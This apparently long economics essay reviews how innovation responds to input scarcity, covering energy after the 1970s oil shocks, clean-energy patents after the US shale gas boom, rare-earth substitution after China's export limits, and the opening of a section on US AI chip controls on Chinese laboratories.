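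The simulation probably makes innovation overtake too early. It mostly uses patent elasticities above one, whereas Popp's later estimate was 0.354. It also assumes that the tax doesn't affect the pre-tax price of energy or any other price.

In the draft, patents reduced energy use in only nine of the 13 industries. The exceptions were aluminium, glass, metal coating, and rolling and casting. Energy intensity in these four had closely followed energy prices, so Popp concluded that new technology had mattered little there.

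Where patents did help, the published study estimates that the median patent saved $14.5 million of energy over its lifetime, in present value. These industries spent an average of $2.25 million on research and development per patent, so they saved more than six dollars per dollar spent, or about four using the draft's lower estimate of $9 million.

Firms may still have had good reason to do so little energy research, because the savings are for the whole industry and the inventing firm receives only some of them. Popp also warns against applying the figure to industries that use less energy. In four industries in the draft, the total cost savings were well below the energy savings, which suggests that the new technology needed more labour or materials.

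Popp also points out that energy intensity kept falling after energy prices peaked in the early 1980s, and argues that firms would not have kept buying new equipment to save energy unless the technology had improved. But slow replacement of old equipment could also explain the continued fall. As long as energy cost more than before 1973, replacing a machine from the 1960s would have saved energy even with a ten-year-old design.

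The years after 1986 provide better evidence of new technology. Energy was cheap again, so if technology had not changed, firms should have gone back to buying energy-intensive machines. In the example above, they would have replaced more than half of all machines within ten years, and energy intensity would have risen noticeably, but it did not.

### Energy-saving technology in the whole economy

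Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, looked for the response in national statistics rather than patents. They concluded that progress in saving energy sped up sharply at the time of the 1970s oil shocks. The figures below come from an earlier version, *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), which covers fossil fuel use from 1949 to 2009, excluding fuel for private cars.

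They treat the economy as if it combined two inputs. One is fossil energy, and the other is a bundle of capital and labour. Each has its own level of technology, which measures how much useful work the economy gets from a unit of that input. Nobody can observe these levels directly, but if firms choose inputs to minimise costs, the level for energy must be

A = (Y/E) × (S/γ)^(ε/(ε − 1))

where Y is output, E is energy use, S is the share of national income spent on energy, γ is a constant, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between energy and the bundle. When ε is close to zero, the last factor hardly changes, and energy-saving technology is simply output per unit of energy.

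| Period | Price of fossil fuel | Yearly growth of energy-saving technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–1973 | Falling | 0.15% |
| 1973–1981 | Rising steeply | 3.69% |
| 1982–1998 | Falling | 1.80% |
| Late 1990s–2009 | Mostly rising | 2.35% |

*Calculated by Hassler and colleagues in the 2012 version, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.02.*

Output per unit of energy grew by an average of 2.44 percent a year over the whole period after 1973. At that rate it doubles in 29 years, compared with more than four centuries at the earlier rate.

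Calculating these growth rates from data requires choosing a value for ε. Suppose energy's share of income doubles in a price shock while output per unit of energy stays the same. The calculated change in energy-saving technology then depends on ε as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied change in technology |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1.4% |
| 0.1 | −7% |
| 0.5 | −50% |
| 0.8 | −94% |

Firms did not cut their energy use sharply in 1973, as they would have if substitution were easy. At an elasticity of 0.8, the formula therefore implies that energy had suddenly become much less useful. With the actual data, it also implies that energy-saving technology grew by more than 50,000 percent between 1980 and 1998, which is absurd. Hassler and colleagues found that the technology series becomes reasonably smooth only when the elasticity is below about 0.05.

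The paper's own estimate of the elasticity is 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127. But its method selects the elasticity that makes technology change as smoothly as possible, so the low value depends partly on the assumption that technology doesn't jump.

Känzig and Williamson (2025), in *Unraveling the Drivers of Energy-saving Technical Change*, provide a more independent check by estimating the elasticity from energy price changes caused by unexpected disruptions to the oil supply. In an earlier version published by the European Central Bank, they report an elasticity of 0.026, with a standard error of 0.023, and alternative estimates from 0.006 to 0.045. Energy-saving technology still speeds up in the 1970s in their data, though somewhat less sharply. The share of services in the economy had no such break in the 1970s, so the shift toward services doesn't explain the speedup.

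The acceleration therefore holds up if substitution is very hard within a quarter or a year, and there is good evidence that it is. It is less clear that technology caused all of the acceleration. In the example with 1,000 machines, energy use hardly changes in the first year and then falls for decades, even though nobody invents anything. The method of Hassler and colleagues would count that whole decline as energy-saving technical change, as it would if people turned down their thermostats. Their measure must therefore include some of what Popp counts as substitution.

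This also makes the national data a poor guide to how fast technology responded. The measured growth rate jumps right after 1973, too early for much new equipment to be in use. Using quarterly data, Känzig and Williamson find that energy-saving technology rises only some time after a price shock, and that patents tend to rise before the technology does. Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks cite work by Ian Sue Wing finding that the price rises of the early 1970s made new equipment more efficient only in the early 1980s.

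Känzig and Williamson also estimate that energy prices account for about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology eight years after a shock. Most of the rest comes from advances unrelated to prices, which were especially important in the 1990s and early 2000s, when the government ran efficiency programmes such as Energy Star. The match with Popp's one-third is a coincidence, because Popp measured how much of the response to prices came from innovation.

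### Less progress in saving other inputs

Engineers who work on saving energy cannot spend the same hours on saving labour or capital. In the 2012 version, technology that saves capital and labour did grow more slowly while energy-saving technology grew faster. Hassler and colleagues smoothed both series to remove short-term swings and found that

energy-saving growth = 2.26 − 1.23 × capital- and labour-saving growth

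with both growth rates in percent a year. One more point of growth in saving capital and labour thus went with 1.23 points less in saving energy.

Energy accounted for only about 5 percent of income. If this equation described a choice that firms faced, giving up a 1 percent saving on the other 95 percent to get a 1.23 percent saving on energy would have raised their costs by almost 0.9 percent. The exchange breaks even only when energy takes about 45 percent of income. This is why the 2012 model, which treats the equation as a real trade-off, predicts that energy's share will eventually approach one half if oil is the only source. The 2019 version predicts a long-run share a little below 10 percent. The gap between these model results suggests that the historical data do not determine the trade-off precisely.

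The slowdown in saving capital and labour also began around 1970, before the first oil shock, so energy prices cannot have started it. Sixty years of smoothed data contain only a few long swings, so two unrelated series can easily appear connected.

The quarterly data better support a smaller trade-off. Känzig and Williamson find that progress in saving capital and labour slows after an energy price shock, and such shocks explain over 15 percent of its variation at horizons of up to ten years. They find only a brief slowdown when energy-saving technology improves for reasons other than price. If research staff were the main constraint, both kinds of energy-saving progress should take them away from other work. Part of the slowdown after price shocks may therefore come from the recessions they cause, when companies have less money for research of any kind.

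An AI laboratory short of compute for experiments would face a similar choice, since researchers who look for experiments that need less compute have less time for other projects.

### Efficiency without higher prices

If most of the response to prices is slow, a government that wants to reduce energy use by a certain date needs a larger price rise. Casey (2017), in *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change*, used a model in which each machine's energy needs are fixed but research can reduce those of the next generation. In this model, cutting US energy use to 60 percent of its 2005 level by 2055 requires energy prices 273 percent higher than without the policy. In the standard model, where firms can substitute capital and labour for energy immediately, 136 percent is enough.

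More efficient machines cost less to run, so people may use them more, which is called the rebound effect. Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks prove that the rebound cannot outweigh the savings when a competitive, profit-maximising firm improves its efficiency because of a price rise. Such a firm changes its technology only in ways that reduce its demand for the expensive input.

The proof does not cover efficiency gains that come without a price rise. In Casey's model, a one-time gain of this kind reduces energy use at first, but it also weakens the incentive for further energy-saving research. Energy use later rises above what it would have been without the gain, and total use over the long run is unchanged.

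## Clean-energy inventors after the fall in US gas prices

The oil shocks made energy expensive, and inventors looked for alternatives. In 2009 natural gas prices fell in North America because drillers had learned to drill sideways and crack shale with high-pressure fluid, releasing gas that had been too costly to extract. US gas production rose by half between 2007 and 2018. Exporters had little capacity to ship gas overseas, so for years it stayed much cheaper in North America than elsewhere.

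Solar, wind and nuclear power compete with gas in electricity generation, so cheap gas lowers the reward for improving them. Economists have also traced the individual inventors in these fields, which helps to show whether a field changes direction because its existing members work differently or because different people join.

### The decline in clean patents

*Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) reports that renewable energy's share of US patent applications fell from 1.9 percent in 2009 to 0.8 percent in 2016. American inventors filed 2,955 green patents, including those for nuclear power and biofuels, in 2009, 1,755 in 2013 and 860 in 2016.

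To see whether gas prices were responsible, Acemoglu and colleagues compared the ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents with the price of gas two years earlier, using data from 32 countries from 1978 to 2016. Among domestic inventors, a 10 percent higher gas price was associated with a 2.5 percent higher ratio, an elasticity of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.10. That elasticity is a little below Popp's 0.354 for energy patents after the oil shocks.

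An elasticity of 0.25 is too small to explain the whole 58 percent fall in renewable energy's share of US patents. It implies that halving the gas price lowers the ratio by 16 percent, and that cutting the price by three-quarters lowers it by 29 percent. The regression leaves out any response that all countries shared in the same year. Including that response makes the link to gas prices stronger, but the estimate then also reflects everything else that changed worldwide.

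Other things changed around the time gas prices fell. The financial crisis had just made it harder to borrow, and Nanda, Younge and Fleming (2014), in *Innovation and Entrepreneurship in Renewable Energy*, describe a dramatic fall in venture capital for renewables and attribute it to structural features of the industry. Chinese factories were also making solar panels much more cheaply, leaving less room for competing designs. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that Chinese competition was the main cause of the decline in clean-energy patenting, because US wind patents fell in the same way and China had a similar reversal. They also find no matching drop in public research spending. However, their regression does not include subsidies for building wind and solar farms or expectations about future climate laws.

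Inventors may also have run out of easy improvements, as Popp thinks they did in the late 1970s. Popp, Pless and colleagues suggest in *Innovation and Entrepreneurship in the Energy Sector* that the existing technologies may have succeeded and needed less further invention.

Clean patents also fell in France and Germany, which do not produce shale gas. Acemoglu and colleagues respond that European inventors sell to the whole world, and that gas became easier to get in Europe too, partly because of a new pipeline from Russia. That is plausible, but it makes the effect of the American gas price harder to separate from other influences, as does the decline in technologies that hardly compete with gas. According to Climate Home News' *Cleantech patent applications plummet, sparking fears for innovation*, patent applications for clean power generation fell by 77 percent between 2011 and 2018,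 but those for clean transport fell too, by 65 percent from their 2014 peak. Cheap gas probably contributed to the decline in clean electricity patents without being the only large cause.

Acemoglu and colleagues also built a model to examine whether the change of direction could last. In the model, cheap gas enlarges the market for fossil-fuel power plants, so more scientists work on improving them, and the improvements enlarge the market further. Under US policies from 2006 to 2020, the boom prevents the country from ever completing the move to clean electricity. It lowers emissions from electricity by about 4.5 percent at first but raises them by 30 to 35 percent by 2100. If the Inflation Reduction Act's subsidies are made permanent, the country completes the move, but much later than it would have without the boom. These are simulations, and the patent data behind them end in 2016, so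 nobody has yet observed a permanent change.

### Linking inventors to gas prices

The model lets scientists switch freely between fossil and clean energy, but patent histories in Dugoua and Gerarden (2025), *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition*, show that real inventors seldom do. In a working paper with the same title, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) group energy inventors by their patents over the previous three years. About 30 percent had patents only in clean electricity (renewables and nuclear power), 60 percent only in fossil fuels and related technologies, such as more efficient combustion or burning waste, and 10 percent in both. Inventors appear this specialised partly because most have few patents. Among the top tenth of inventors, 53 percent had worked in both areas.

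Nobody knows which gas price an inventor has in mind, so Dugoua and Gerarden assume that it depends on where the inventor's employers do business. They calculate a price for each inventor as

ln P = Σⱼ sⱼ Σ꜀ wⱼ꜀ ln P꜀

where sⱼ is the share of the inventor's patents filed with firm j, P꜀ is the gas price in country c, and wⱼ꜀ is the weight of that country for the firm. The weight is larger if the firm has filed more of its energy patents there and if the country has a larger economy.

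Suppose a firm has filed half of its energy patents in the United States and half in Germany, and the American economy is four times as large. The American gas price gets a weight of 0.8 and the German price 0.2. If the American price halves and the German one stays the same, the price for the firm's inventors falls by 43 percent. The price doesn't change for inventors at a firm that patents only in Germany. Dugoua and Gerarden compare changes in the output of such inventors, after allowing for each person's usual productivity, events common to all inventors in a year, national income and public research spending.

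Clean technology can also affect gas prices, since wind farms reduce demand for gas. Dugoua and Gerarden therefore made a second set of estimates using only the price changes that came with the shale boom. Their instrument is an indicator that equals one for the United States and Canada from 2009 and zero otherwise, combined across countries and firms with the same weights. They first estimated how much of each inventor's gas price the indicator and the controls could explain, then added the unexplained part to the patent equation as a further control, so that the elasticity reflects only the boom's price changes. The indicator accounts for 51 percent of the variation in gas prices that remains after the controls. It is useful because the boom came from drilling technology rather than the work of clean-energy inventors, and because people expected the low prices to last.

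### How existing inventors responded

The article's online appendix, Dugoua and Gerarden (2024), has the most recent detailed estimates. It covers 101,839 inventors who already had a clean patent.

| Measure of clean patenting | Previous year's gas price | Shale boom only | Past three years' gas prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | 0.40 (0.04) | 0.31 (0.06) | 0.42 (0.05) |
| Weighted by citations | 0.45 (0.05) | 0.60 (0.08) | 0.41 (0.07) |
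| Divided among co-inventors | 0.37 (0.05) | 0.21 (0.07) | 0.44 (0.06) |

*Price elasticities of patents per existing inventor from Dugoua and Gerarden, with standard errors in brackets. All allow for the inventor's career stage; without this, they are mostly higher.*

With an elasticity of 0.40, halving the price of gas reduces an existing inventor's clean patents by about 24 percent. The response is also fairly quick. Within two years, 67 percent of the three-year effect has occurred if every inventor on a patent gets full credit, or 92 percent if co-inventors share the credit. Dugoua and Gerarden limited their model to effects within three years because a survey of inventors had found that 80 to 90 percent of patents take three years of research or less. The model therefore cannot detect later effects.

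The standard errors are too small because they treat inventors as independent, although many face the same national gas price. In a linear version of the model, grouping inventors by country raises the standard error from 0.026 to 0.093. If the main estimate of 0.40 is uncertain to the same degree, its 95 percent range is roughly 0.1 to 0.7. The estimates that use only the shale boom are probably even less certain because they depend on a single event in two neighbouring countries.

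It is also unclear whether gas prices affect the most valuable inventions. The estimate from the shale boom is higher when patents are weighted by citations, and Dugoua and Gerarden suggest that a lasting price change matters more for ambitious research. But for inventions filed in the United States, Europe and Japan, which are usually more valuable, the elasticity is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08. With three years of prices, it is slightly negative. Few clean inventions are filed in all three, so these estimates may be unreliable.

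Some of the response comes from inventors shifting their time between clean energy and other work. Under a wider definition of clean technology that includes batteries and smart grids, a lasting 10 percent rise in the gas price reduces clean inventors' patents outside energy by about 5 percent. When gas prices fell, many of these inventors presumably did more work outside energy.

The estimates miss inventors who stopped patenting. Each inventor's record ends with their last patent, so someone who quit in 2010 because gas was cheap is left out of the 2011 data instead of being counted as having no patents that year. In a July 2023 draft, Dugoua and Gerarden report that the number of energy inventors fell after 2012, most of all in clean energy. The full response to a price fall could therefore be larger than the estimates in the table.

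### Who joins the field

Inventors who already had a clean patent produced only 46 percent of clean patents between 1990 and the late 2010s. The rest came from people without one, whom Dugoua and Gerarden divide into three groups. To measure how entry responds to gas prices, they counted how many people from each group filed a first clean patent with each firm between 2000 and 2014.

| Inventors | Share of clean patents | Elasticity, previous year's price | Elasticity, past three years' prices | Share of extra patents after a price rise |
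|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in clean energy | 46% | 0.37 (0.05) | 0.44 (0.06) | 81% or 66% |
| New to patenting | 32% | 0.21 (0.13) | 0.51 (0.17) | 12% or 20% |
| From outside energy | 19% | 0.12 (0.11) | 0.20 (0.16) | 3% or 4% |
| From fossil fuels and related fields | 4% | 0.14 (0.10) | 0.65 (0.12) | 3% or 10% |

*Estimates by Dugoua and Gerarden, with standard errors in brackets. The elasticities are for patents per inventor in the first row and for the number of entrants in the others. The last column gives the results with one and with three years of prices.*

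Over three years, people from fossil-fuel fields respond the most, but they are too few to add much to the total. The estimate for people new to patenting is almost as high, and the difference is well within the margin of error. In the 2023 working paper, the order of the two groups was reversed.

People from outside energy produced almost a fifth of clean patents but show no clear response to gas prices. Many had worked on semiconductors, which solar cells are made of, so advances in their own field may have mattered more than the price of a competing fuel. They tended to file their first clean patent with a firm they had not worked with before. On average, energy made up 10 percent of patents at their old firms and 31 percent at the new ones, so joining the field often seems to involve changing employers as well as learning a new subject.

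The last column of the table comes from a simulation of a lasting 54 percent rise in the gas price, about the effect of charging $51 per tonne of carbon dioxide. When the model includes three years of prices, inventors file 57,307 extra clean patents over ten years (standard error 6,828), an increase of 36 percent over the 2014 rate. When it includes only the previous year's price, they file 39,508 extra patents. The appendix reports the 36 percent increase for this smaller number, but the elasticities imply about 25 percent.

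The simulation treats the effect of a price rise as the reverse of the effect of a price fall, although much of the evidence comes from a fall. A firm can cancel a solar project in a week, but it may need years to find and train people for a new one. The response to a rise could therefore be slower than these estimates suggest, especially for entrants.

### The time it takes to change a field

Existing inventors respond within a year or two because they already have the skills. Changes in the number of new inventors take longer to affect total innovation, even if entry responds just as strongly to prices, because each year's newcomers are a small part of the field.

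In a hypothetical field of 1,000 inventors, 100 people join each year and a tenth of the members leave. The elasticities imply that a lasting price rise of 54 percent would make each existing inventor roughly 20 percent more productive and increase entry by roughly 25 percent. The higher productivity soon adds 20 percent to the field's output. The 25 extra newcomers a year add only 2.5 percent in the first year, 10 percent by the fifth and 16 percent by the tenth, and they add more than the productivity gain after about 15 years. Over the first ten years, they account for about a third of the total increase, much as in the simulation with three years of prices.

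If AI research works similarly, the first response to a shortage of experiment compute will depend mainly on how many researchers already know how to save compute. A field with few such researchers could change slowly even if its elasticity per person were high.

Entry may respond later than the three-year estimates can show. The yearly effects are too erratic to date newcomers' response reliably. Patent records also contain nothing about education or earlier jobs, so someone who is new to patenting may have worked in clean energy for years. A student who chooses solar physics because gas is expensive may file a first patent a decade later. Mehic (2026), in *Inventing Green*, documents an extreme delay unrelated to prices. People exposed to fallout as children were more likely to become green inventors, but the effect on patents appeared only in the early 2000s, as they began their careers.

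Higher spending may not shorten this delay. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025) point out in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* that if the supply of inventors hardly responds to demand, more money for research may mostly raise the wages of existing inventors.

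## Rare earths after China's export limits of 2010

Manufacturers that use rare earths have fewer alternatives than British mills, which could replace American cotton with Indian, or power companies, which can replace gas with wind. Rare earths are 17 metals with unusual magnetic, catalytic and light-emitting properties. Neodymium goes into the strong permanent magnets in electric motors and wind turbines. Cerium and lanthanum serve as catalysts in oil refineries and car exhausts. Europium phosphors give screens their red light.

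According to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025), no other known element can replace europium in screens or erbium in fibre-optic cables. Carmakers could switch to ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, but the motors would be about 30 percent heavier.

Most products need very little of these metals. By the same study's estimates, making $1,000 worth of car parts takes 41 cents' worth of the five most widely used rare earths, including what suppliers use. Even a tenfold price rise would add less than $4 to the cost, but running out could stop the production line. The shadow price of the last few grams can therefore be far above the market price.

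China produced 27 percent of the world's rare earths in 1990 and 98 percent of mine output in 2009. The metals are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but they are so chemically similar that separating them is slow and expensive, and the ores often contain radioactive thorium. Plants in the United States, France and Japan had closed as cheaper Chinese supplies replaced their output.

### The export limits and the price spike

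China had been reducing its rare earth export quotas since 2005. In July 2010 it cut the quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats in disputed waters, and China stopped rare earth shipments to Japan. It raised export taxes in January 2011, and in May it added quotas on iron alloys containing rare earths.

*Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risks of demand destruction*, an April 2025 analysis by the consultancy Adamas Intelligence, tracks the price of dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat.

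| Date | Dysprosium oxide, dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|
| January 2009 | 91 |
| January 2010 | 129 |
| January 2011 | 343 |
| May 2011 | 799 |
| August 2011 | 2,377 |
| December 2012 | 748 |
| 2016 | About 180 |

The price more than doubled in the first half of 2010, before the embargo on Japan, and then rose only modestly until December. Most of the spike came in 2011, when buyers were panicking and China was closing illegal mines. Other rare earths also became at least ten times as expensive, and the price of cerium rose 45-fold.

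New mines did little to help. An Australian company began processing rare earths in Malaysia in 2013, and the main American mine reopened but soon closed again when its owner went bankrupt. China removed its quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

### Patents in exposed industries

Alfaro and colleagues tested whether industries that depended more on rare earths did more after 2010 to use less of them. They searched granted patents for the names of the elements, their compounds and terms such as "rare earth magnet", and found about 30,000 worldwide. They then used the language model GPT-4 to match each patent to an industry, based on its title and abstract, and to classify whether the invention made better use of rare earths or helped to replace them. About 60 percent met this criterion.

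The test is rather loose. One patent that passed covers golf balls made from rubber produced with a neodymium catalyst, which doesn't obviously save any neodymium. Some of the patents may describe better products that would increase demand for rare earths.

The study measures an industry's exposure as

exposure = Σ tₑ × cₑ

where tₑ is the value of element e that the industry and its suppliers need per dollar of final sales, and cₑ is an index from 0 to 100 of how hard the element is to replace. The index comes from expert assessments of the technology available in 2008, so later inventions cannot affect it. It rates elements rather than uses, however. Makers of nickel-metal hydride batteries appear highly exposed because they need lanthanum, although lithium-ion batteries were already a good alternative.

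Outside China, industries that were one standard deviation more exposed had 7.4 percent more of these patents after 2010. The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 12 percent. The comparison controls for each industry's total patenting, subsidies and export demand, so a general boom in electric cars or wind turbines should not explain all of the difference.

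The 7.4 percent refers to the accumulated stock of patents, so the increase in yearly patenting must have been larger. Suppose an industry had 100 such patents at the end of 2009 and would normally have added 10 a year. Its stock would have averaged 150 over the nine years to 2018. Raising that average by 7.4 percent would take about 12.2 new patents a year instead of 10, an increase of 22 percent.

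The main estimate for Japan is about two-thirds larger than the average outside China. The estimate for China is small, but too uncertain to rule out an equally strong response there. Directly comparing the same industries inside and outside China gives clearer evidence that the response was stronger outside.

The study estimates one average effect for 2010 to 2018, so the evidence on timing comes from its charts. Until 2010, patents in the most exposed quarter of industries grew at about the same rate as in other industries. The gap then widened until the mid-2010s. In the main rare earth technologies, such as magnets and catalysts, the surge in yearly patent grants was gone after 2015.

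These dates are probably too late, because the study dates patents by when they were granted rather than when they were applied for. The decline after 2015 partly reflects a fall in applications some years earlier, when prices had already dropped. Alfaro and colleagues note in slides from March 2026 that the average effect also holds with application dates.

Exports of the more exposed industries also grew faster, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of exposure, or about 3 percent over nine years. The extra growth came mainly from larger quantities rather than higher prices. This compares industries in the same country, so it doesn't show that the restrictions helped exposed industries overall. Some of the difference may be a rebound from the collapse in trade in 2009, which hit cars and machinery hard.

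### What the trade model adds

Alfaro and colleagues built a model to estimate the cost to whole countries. In the model, each industry combines rare earths with labour, and inventors can improve either input. As in the cotton model, they concentrate on the scarce input if the elasticity of substitution is below one, and on the other if it is above one.

The estimated elasticities for broad industries range from 0.77 for transport equipment to 1.39 for textiles. Alfaro and colleagues found lower values for narrower groups such as vehicle motors and permanent magnets.

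We can turn these figures into price elasticities of innovation. In the model, a 1 percent rise in the price of rare earths relative to wages changes the ratio of patents for saving rare earths to patents for saving labour by

(1 − ε)(μ − 1) / [μ − ε + δ(μ − 1)(1 − ε)] percent

where ε is the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labour, μ measures how easily one invention replaces another, and δ captures how much inventors help or hinder each other. With the study's values of 6.5 for μ and −1.7 for δ, the price elasticity is 0.34 for transport equipment, less than 0.1 for electronics and negative for textiles.

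The price elasticity for transport equipment is almost the same as Popp's for energy, but it is very uncertain. When Alfaro and colleagues used each region's earlier dependence on Chinese imports to isolate the price changes, their estimate of ε for transport equipment fell from 0.77 to 0.59. With the other values unchanged, the lower ε raises the price elasticity to about 1.1.

In the model, China's restrictions are an export tax that triples the price abroad relative to the price in China. The table shows the effect on consumption, with and without a response from inventors.

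| | Inventors respond | Technology stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| China | +0.030% | +0.120% |
| Europe | −0.021% | −0.076% |
| Japan | −0.012% | −0.047% |
| United States | −0.009% | −0.039% |

In a simulation by Alfaro and colleagues, innovation avoids about three-quarters of the loss outside China. They chose δ to match the patent response they had already estimated, so this result is not further evidence that innovation occurred. The model also compares two end states, so it cannot show how long the adjustment took. Because the tax lowers prices inside China, the relative price abroad rises by only about two-thirds in the model, judging by the changes in patenting. The actual spike was far larger but brief.

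Alfaro and colleagues suggest in their slides that US limits on AI chip exports could backfire in the same way. But even the most dependent industry in their data spends less than 1 percent of its sales revenue on rare earths. Compute is one of the largest costs of an AI lab, so better methods would have to save much more to make up for a shortage.

### Magnets with less dysprosium

Magnets are an example of what some of this inventive work achieved. A neodymium magnet in a motor must resist the motor's opposing magnetic field. This resistance, called coercivity, falls as the magnet heats up, and motors run at 150 to 180 °C, as *High coercivity permanent magnets without reliance on scarce elements* explains. Adding dysprosium restores the coercivity. Magnets for hybrid cars traditionally contained 8 to 10 percent dysprosium by weight, according to *Development of Heavy-Rare-Earth-Free Hot-Deformed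 Nd-Fe-B Magnets*, published by Japan's science ministry (MEXT).

The magnet consists of tiny crystal grains separated by boundary layers a few nanometres thick. Manufacturers used to mix dysprosium throughout the alloy, but it raises coercivity mostly near the surfaces of the grains. In a newer process, grain boundary diffusion, they heat the magnet with dysprosium on its surface, and the dysprosium spreads inward along the boundaries. This gives the same coercivity with roughly half the dysprosium.

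Japanese research organisations and suppliers introduced the process around 2005. Magnetics Magazine's *Dysprosium 2.0* reports that it drew little interest at first and that people began to use it as dysprosium prices rose.

Low prices explain the earlier lack of interest in using less dysprosium. In January 2009, a kilogram of magnets with 9 percent dysprosium required about $10 worth of dysprosium oxide, so halving the dysprosium content saved $5, before subtracting the cost of the extra processing. In August 2011, the same change saved more than $120.

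Later designs went further. *Development of Rare Earth-saving Magnet Using Localized Diffusion Method* (2013) describes a motor in which engineers added dysprosium only to the parts of the magnet where they had calculated that the opposing field was strongest. The motor performed as well as one with conventional magnets.

In 2016, Honda and Daido Steel announced a magnet for hybrid motors made without the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium. Canadian Manufacturing's *Honda, Daido develop first hybrid vehicle motor free of heavy rare earths* describes it as the first of its kind. On its own, the new magnet performed only as well as a conventional one with 4 to 5 percent dysprosium, about half the amount hybrid motors had needed. Honda made up the difference by reshaping the magnet and the rotor to weaken the magnetic field opposing the magnet's own.

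| Design | Date | Dysprosium in a hybrid car's magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed throughout the alloy | Standard until about 2005 | 8–10% |
| Concentrated at grain boundaries | Available from about 2005, widely used from about 2010 | About 4–5% |
| New magnet and redesigned motor | 2016 | None |

*The figure for grain boundary diffusion applies the reported saving of about half to the traditional content.*

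Halving dysprosium use was quick because the method had already existed for about five years. Eliminating dysprosium took until five years after the price peak, by which time its price had fallen by more than 90 percent.

### Work already under way

Other work on saving rare earths began before the main shock. NISTEP, a Japanese institute for science policy, reports that a council to promote research on motor magnets started on 17 June 2010, weeks before the large quota cut. General Motors applied for a patent in January 2011 on a coating process that cuts the use of dysprosium and terbium by at least 20 percent. Its engineers had probably started before the price spike, although the company mentions the lack of a domestic supply in its application.

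Japanese manufacturers may have done this early work because they expected a shortage. China's export quotas had been shrinking since 2005, and a draft plan in August 2009 suggested that China might ban exports of five rare earths. If so, comparing patents before and after 2010 understates the total response, because the earlier period already includes part of it.

### After prices fell

The surge in patents faded, but some of the resulting techniques remained in use. At the 2016 price, grain boundary diffusion still saved about $9 of dysprosium per kilogram of magnets, more than before the spike, and manufacturers already had the equipment. Companies also kept developing alternatives. Toyota announced a magnet with less neodymium in 2018, and Nissan and BMW introduced motors without permanent magnets in the early 2020s.

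Carmakers as a whole returned to rare earths. Adamas Intelligence reports that cars with motors free of rare earths rose from less than 1 percent of electric car sales in 2010 to over 12 percent in late 2017, then fell back to about 3 percent. It calls the rise a deliberate response to the price spike. This probably overstates the effect of the spike, since Tesla had already used a motor without magnets in its first car in 2008, and its growing sales would have raised the share anyway.

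Recycling did not become widespread either. Sprecher, Daigo and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Novel indicators for the quantification of resilience in critical material supply chains* that widespread recycling would require a much longer shortage. Each magnet needed less dysprosium, but manufacturers made many more magnets, and world production and use of rare earths roughly doubled between 2010 and 2025.

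### The controls of 2025

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. China still produced over 91 percent of the world's refined rare earths in 2024 and met 98 percent of European demand, according to *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025). Fifteen years of innovation had reduced the amount of dysprosium in a magnet, but most users had no source outside China.

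In October 2025 China announced controls on five more elements and on some foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, but suspended them a month later. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the licensing rules of April 2025 remain in force. Asiatopro's *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か* (2026) adds that Japan's trade promotion agency considers the April rules the most disruptive so far, judging by the number of companies that asked it for help.

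A factory that has halved its use of dysprosium can run twice as long on its stocks, but it must still stop if they run out before a licence arrives. Magnets without dysprosium or terbium offer better protection because neodymium is not among the seven controlled elements, though most of it still comes from China.

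## Chinese AI laboratories under US chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese laboratories relied on chips from the American company Nvidia, and Chinese manufacturers could not supply enough good replacements. Like China's rare earth restrictions, the controls cut off foreign users of an input but not domestic ones. This case is the closest to a shortage of experiment compute, because the scarce input is compute itself. But the shock is hard to date, because the US government has tightened the rules, relaxed them and tightened them again.

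### How binding the controls were

The first controls covered the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, which it could sell in China without a licence. At this stage, Chinese laboratories could still buy large numbers of chips, though of somewhat lower quality.

A stricter rule closed this gap from 17 November 2023, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. But laboratories kept the H800s they had already bought and could also buy the H20, another Nvidia chip designed to comply with the rules. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* notes that the H20 beats the H100 at some of the work of running finished models, so the shortage fell mainly on training. Companies could also buy smuggled chips or rent chips in other countries,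 according to Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*.

In December 2024 the US tightened its limits on chipmaking equipment, which made it harder for China to produce its own chips later but did not reduce its existing stock. In January 2025 the US government issued a worldwide licensing framework for AI chips, then rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect, so the framework itself had little effect (*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives the history). Its withdrawal may have mattered more. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it left an opening for a year for Chinese companies to buy chips for their units abroad, and that it is unclear how many they bought. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that such purchases have required a licence since November 2023, although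 the government confirmed this only on 31 May 2026. Data centres could keep the chips they already had.

Meanwhile, the government had relaxed another rule. From 15 January 2026, officials considered licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

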